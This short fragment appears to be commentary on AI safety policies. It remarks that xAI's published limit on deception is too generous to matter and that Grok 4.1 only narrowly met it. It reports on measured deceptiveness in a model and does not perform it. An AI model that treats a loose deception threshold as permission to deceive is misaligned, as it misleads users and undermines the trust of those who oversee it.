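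A published limit can also be too generous to matter, like xAI's limit on deception, which Grok 4.1 narrowly met.
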